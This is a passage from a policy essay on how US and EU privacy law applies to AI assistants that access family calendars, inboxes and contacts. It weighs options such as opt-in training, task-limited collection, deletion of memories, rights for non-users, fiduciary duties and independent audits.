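The Path case would cover an assistant that uploaded contacts after the user had said no, but not one whose maker disclosed the upload somewhere in its terms and whose user pressed "allow". Deception law also gives careful companies a reason to promise little. And only the user was misled in the Path case, because Path had promised nothing to the friends in the address book.

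An unfairness claim suits those friends better, since they could not have avoided the upload. In 2024, for example, the FTC accused Blackbaud, which sells software to schools and charities, of unfairly keeping data for years longer than it needed to, and treated this as a separate violation. The FTC would still have to prove substantial harm, which is difficult when the harm is having a stranger's phone number stored on a server.

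### State laws and Maryland's stricter rule

More than 20 states have general privacy laws. Most require a company to limit data collection to what is reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed. The company chooses the purposes, so it can widen the limit by rewriting its privacy policy.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has covered companies' use of data since April 2026, instead limits collection to what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate" to provide a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Collection of sensitive data, which includes health information and data about a known child, must be "strictly necessary", and companies may not sell such data. Joanna asked only for help with a timetable, so using Ella's clinic visits to train a language model would be very hard to defend in Maryland.

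The law refers to a service requested by "the consumer to whom the data pertains", but Joanna's aunt, who doesn't use the assistant, requested nothing. Read literally, the law would stop an assistant from collecting any email that mentions the aunt's illness, and would cause trouble for ordinary email services too. Courts will probably avoid that reading. Under either reading, the law does not protect the teacher, because it does not cover people acting in the course of their jobs. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, and until April 2027 may first give a company 60 days to fix a violation.

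California has the most active enforcement. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million after the state's attorney general accused it of several violations, including sending advertisers article titles that implied a reader's diagnosis. The state argued that this broke California's version of purpose limitation, because readers would not expect it. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million over opt-out requests that it had not applied across all of a person's devices and streaming services. A similar question could arise if someone opts out in one of a company's assistants but keeps using another. Neither case addressed whether an assistant may read a user's whole inbox.

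Congress may remove the states' role in privacy law. The SECURE Data Act, a Republican proposal for a national privacy standard, would replace 22 state laws, according to *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026). Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that at a House hearing in June 2026, supporters called the bill a commonsense extension of those laws and opponents called it a weak framework that favoured companies. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) lists a software industry group and the privacy organisation EPIC among the witnesses.

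Small companies can fairly complain that privacy laws differ from state to state. A start-up like Fambot has to follow different rules for families in Baltimore and Dallas. But a national law that copied the model most states use would end Maryland's rule just as it started to apply.

A second proposal, a bipartisan House plan, would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). A state rule on training data might count as an AI law, a privacy law or both, so companies and states would probably argue in court over which it is. Later in June, House members also agreed on changes to a children's internet safety bill, with provisions on privacy and data brokers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). None of the three proposals appears to have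 become law by early December.

### Training and advertising off by default

One proposal for tightening the law would require companies to get people's permission before training AI on their data. Jennifer King and her colleagues at Stanford recommended this opt-in rule, and noyb also wants companies to ask first. A user could then connect a calendar, change no settings, and know that the company would use the entries only to answer that user's requests.

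The companies' argument that volunteers are unrepresentative has some merit for what users type. It is much weaker for data from connected accounts, where most of the words belong to other people, who have no setting to change. Anthropic already excludes raw connector content from training, so developers can evidently manage without it. A law could require opt-in for connected accounts and leave typed conversations to be debated separately. This would protect the people who have the least say in how their data is used, while restricting only the data that developers have the weakest claim to.

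The EU's Digital Markets Act partly limits the use of personal data for advertising by requiring the largest platforms to get consent before they combine personal data from one of their main services with data from another. In the United States, Meta's promise to keep Muse's conversations out of its ad systems is voluntary, and Meta could withdraw it by changing its terms and telling users. In 2024, FTC staff warned that companies that quietly change their terms to use data for AI may be acting unfairly or deceptively. An openly announced change would be harder to challenge.

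### Collection limited to the task

Under a rule like Maryland's, an assistant that Joanna asked about Thursday would read that day's calendar entries and might need the school's newsletter, but it would not read ten years of old appointments. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) similarly calls for "minimal and momentary access", with no consent screens where users accept everything at once. EPIC has campaigned for state laws with this kind of limit.

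An assistant restricted to explicit requests would not warn Joanna about Thursday's early closing unless she asked, and that warning is probably the most useful thing it could give her.

Some requests are ongoing, though. If Joanna asks the assistant to warn her about changes to the school day, it needs to read every new message from Ashgrove School, but none from her solicitor. This option would therefore oblige companies to offer narrower connectors than many do now, perhaps limited by sender or subject. Users would have to set these up, and some parents will find that more trouble than it's worth. Lawyers would also dispute the meaning of "reasonably necessary" until a few decisions had settled it. Even so, this option does the most of the seven to prevent harm, because a company cannot leak, misuse or be forced to hand over an email that it never fetched.

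### Separate consent for contacts and children

A narrower idea is for the assistant to ask again when the data is mostly about other people. Joanna's approval of the calendar would not cover the 27 families on the class list, or a stored profile of Ella. The assistant would have to ask for each of these on a separate screen. The separate parental consent in the amended COPPA rule is a precedent. Privacy International's objection to accept-all screens also supports this approach.

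Critics can reasonably object that this consent comes from the wrong person, since the other 26 families still get no choice. It also gives Joanna one more box to click, and people who see many prompts pay less attention to each, as Anthropic found with its programming tool.

A separate consent screen cannot replace the other families' agreement, but it can remind users who hadn't thought of them. It would also stop companies from using a single list of permissions to take the address book along with the calendar. To avoid adding to consent fatigue, the law should require the extra question only for bulk transfers and lasting profiles, not for a request such as "Invite Anna".

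### Retention limits and deletion that reaches memories

When a user disconnects a calendar from an AI assistant today, summaries, memories and inferences may remain. A stronger rule would require the company to delete the data it had copied, and anything it had inferred from that data, within a fixed period after disconnection, unless the user chose to keep something. The Spanish guidance already recommends separating memories, removing unneeded data from them and setting strict retention periods, according to the law firm Pearl Cohen. In *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?*, Privacy International says people should be able to delete any data that an assistant has accessed and used.

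A memory often has more than one source, so it can be unclear whether to delete it when the user deletes one of them. "Ella has diabetes" might come from the clinic entry, the email about test strips and something Joanna typed in March. If Joanna deletes one of these, a workable rule would be to delete the memory too, unless a source she has kept supports it. The company would then have to record where each memory came from. The research system GAAP does something similar when it labels data at its source, so this is feasible, though GAAP's slowness suggests it could slow the assistant down.

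Removing one family's emails from a trained model is not practical, so a useful limit has to apply before training. Regulators can make companies delete whole models that were trained unlawfully, as the FTC did in 2021 with face-recognition models that Everalbum, a photo app, had built with its users' pictures. Any limit on how long companies keep data will have exceptions. In 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats that users had deleted, and the order applied to new deletions for about four months.

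### Rights for people who never signed up

In the EU, non-users already have most of the rights that users do. A child's teacher, for example, can ask a company what data it holds about her, have mistakes corrected and object to certain uses. If a company gets her data from someone else, it must normally tell her, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. In 2021 Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million for a lack of transparency. Part of the decision concerned non-users' phone numbers, which WhatsApp took from its users' address books. WhatsApp has challenged the decision in court.

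American law is weaker here. California lets residents delete only the information that a business collected *from* them, so the teacher could not use that right to remove what came through Joanna's inbox. Virginia's law also covers data that a company obtained about a person.

Exercising these rights could intrude on someone else's privacy. To answer the teacher, a company would have to search its customers' inboxes for her name and then decide how much of Joanna's correspondence to show her. Even confirming that it holds her data might reveal which parents use the product. If Dan, Ella's father, made the request during a custody dispute, he might learn what Joanna had told her assistant about him. Under the GDPR, the right to a copy of one's data must not harm other people's rights, and the company is left to balance the two.

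The law might protect non-users better by forbidding companies to link what different customers' accounts hold about the same non-user, or to train on it, whether or not that person ever asks. This would require no search, and it would help the teacher more than a right to write to companies she can't name. Joanna would lose nothing, because her own assistant could still remember who the teacher is.

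### A duty of loyalty

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed in 2016 that some technology companies should count as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in the interest of a client who depends on them and cannot easily check their work. Balkin argued that people are in much the same position with companies that collect their data, so the companies should owe them duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. US Senator Brian Schatz has introduced a bill along these lines, the Data Care Act, several times.

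For Joanna, this would matter most when the assistant acts. If she asked it to find a bicycle for Ella, it would not be allowed to favour a seller for paying the company more. It also would not be allowed to use its notes on which prompts work best on her to get her to spend. Neither minimisation nor consent deals very well with these abuses, since the company might have every right to hold the data.

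The main critique of the information fiduciary proposal is still *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, published in 2019 by David Pozen and Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC. They pointed out that directors already owe duties to their company and its shareholders, and asked what happens when those duties conflict with users' interests. They doubted the comparison with doctors, because doctors don't depend on showing patients advertisements for their income. They also worried that a vague duty of loyalty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from stronger measures, such as limits on their size or business models.

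Balkin answered that directors have to obey the law like anyone else, so a legal duty to users would limit how they pursue profit. He also said his proposal was meant to work alongside competition law. The first answer seems right, but the second depends on politics, and Khan and Pozen may be correct that legislators who pass one law feel less need to pass another.

Their point about business models applies to some assistants more than others. Paying a company $20 a month for an agent that books and negotiates looks much more like hiring a professional than using a social network does. An agent that takes a cut of each purchase is closer to the case that worried them.

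A duty of loyalty raises a further problem for families. A perfectly loyal assistant would be loyal to Joanna, the account holder, and might help her build a record against Dan or read Ella's messages. Balkin has argued elsewhere that companies also owe the public a duty not to shift the harms of their algorithms onto people who aren't their customers. That duty is separate, so a law on loyalty would have to include it expressly to protect anyone but the account holder.

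### Independent audits

Parents cannot check most of the privacy promises made about these assistants. An auditor could create a test family, connect its calendar, delete an entry and see whether the assistant still returned it. Privacy International calls for regular audits by users and third parties, and Salha-Galvan and Xu have proposed audits that follow an assistant over many interactions.

Privacy audits have a discouraging record. An FTC order required Facebook to get outside assessments every two years. The assessor, PwC, found Facebook's privacy controls effective for a period when people inside the company were learning of the Cambridge Analytica affair. Facebook chose and paid PwC, which relied on what management told it for much of the work. Path's 20 years of assessments were of the same type.

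The security company that examined WhatsApp's private AI feature found flaws because it tested the system itself instead of reading the policy, and it published the results. A law could require audits of this kind, let the regulator approve the auditor, and make companies publish the findings after they have had time to fix the flaws. Small firms would struggle to pay for these audits, so the requirement should probably start with companies above a certain size. Audits also only show whether a company keeps its promises, so a company whose terms permit training on a connected inbox could do so and still pass.

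### What needs new law

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Option | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Training off by default | Enforcement might achieve it, but a clear rule needs new law | New law |
| Advertising use off by default | Enforcement, for the largest platforms | New law |
| Collection limited to the task | Enforcement | Enforcement in Maryland, new law in most other states |
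| Separate consent for contacts and children | Partly enforcement; a fixed rule needs new law | New law, except for what COPPA covers |
| Retention limits and full deletion | Enforcement, with guidance on memories | Enforcement of promises and some state rights; otherwise new law |
| Rights for non-users | Enforcement; a ban on linking accounts may need new law | Mostly new law |
| Duty of loyalty | New law | New law |
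| Independent audits | Regulators can already audit; routine published audits need new law | The FTC can require them when it settles a case; otherwise new law |

For Europeans, much depends on whether regulators use their powers and whether the Omnibus leaves those powers intact. A decision applying data minimisation to a single large assistant would do more for European families than another set of principles. But it would be slow, because a case against a company based in Ireland can take years and then go to court.

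American families mostly need legislation, and they are most likely to get it from the states. Maryland's attorney general could bring the first case to really test a task-based limit without waiting for Congress. If Congress overrides the state laws first, the federal law's data minimisation rule will matter more to Joanna than anything else in it.
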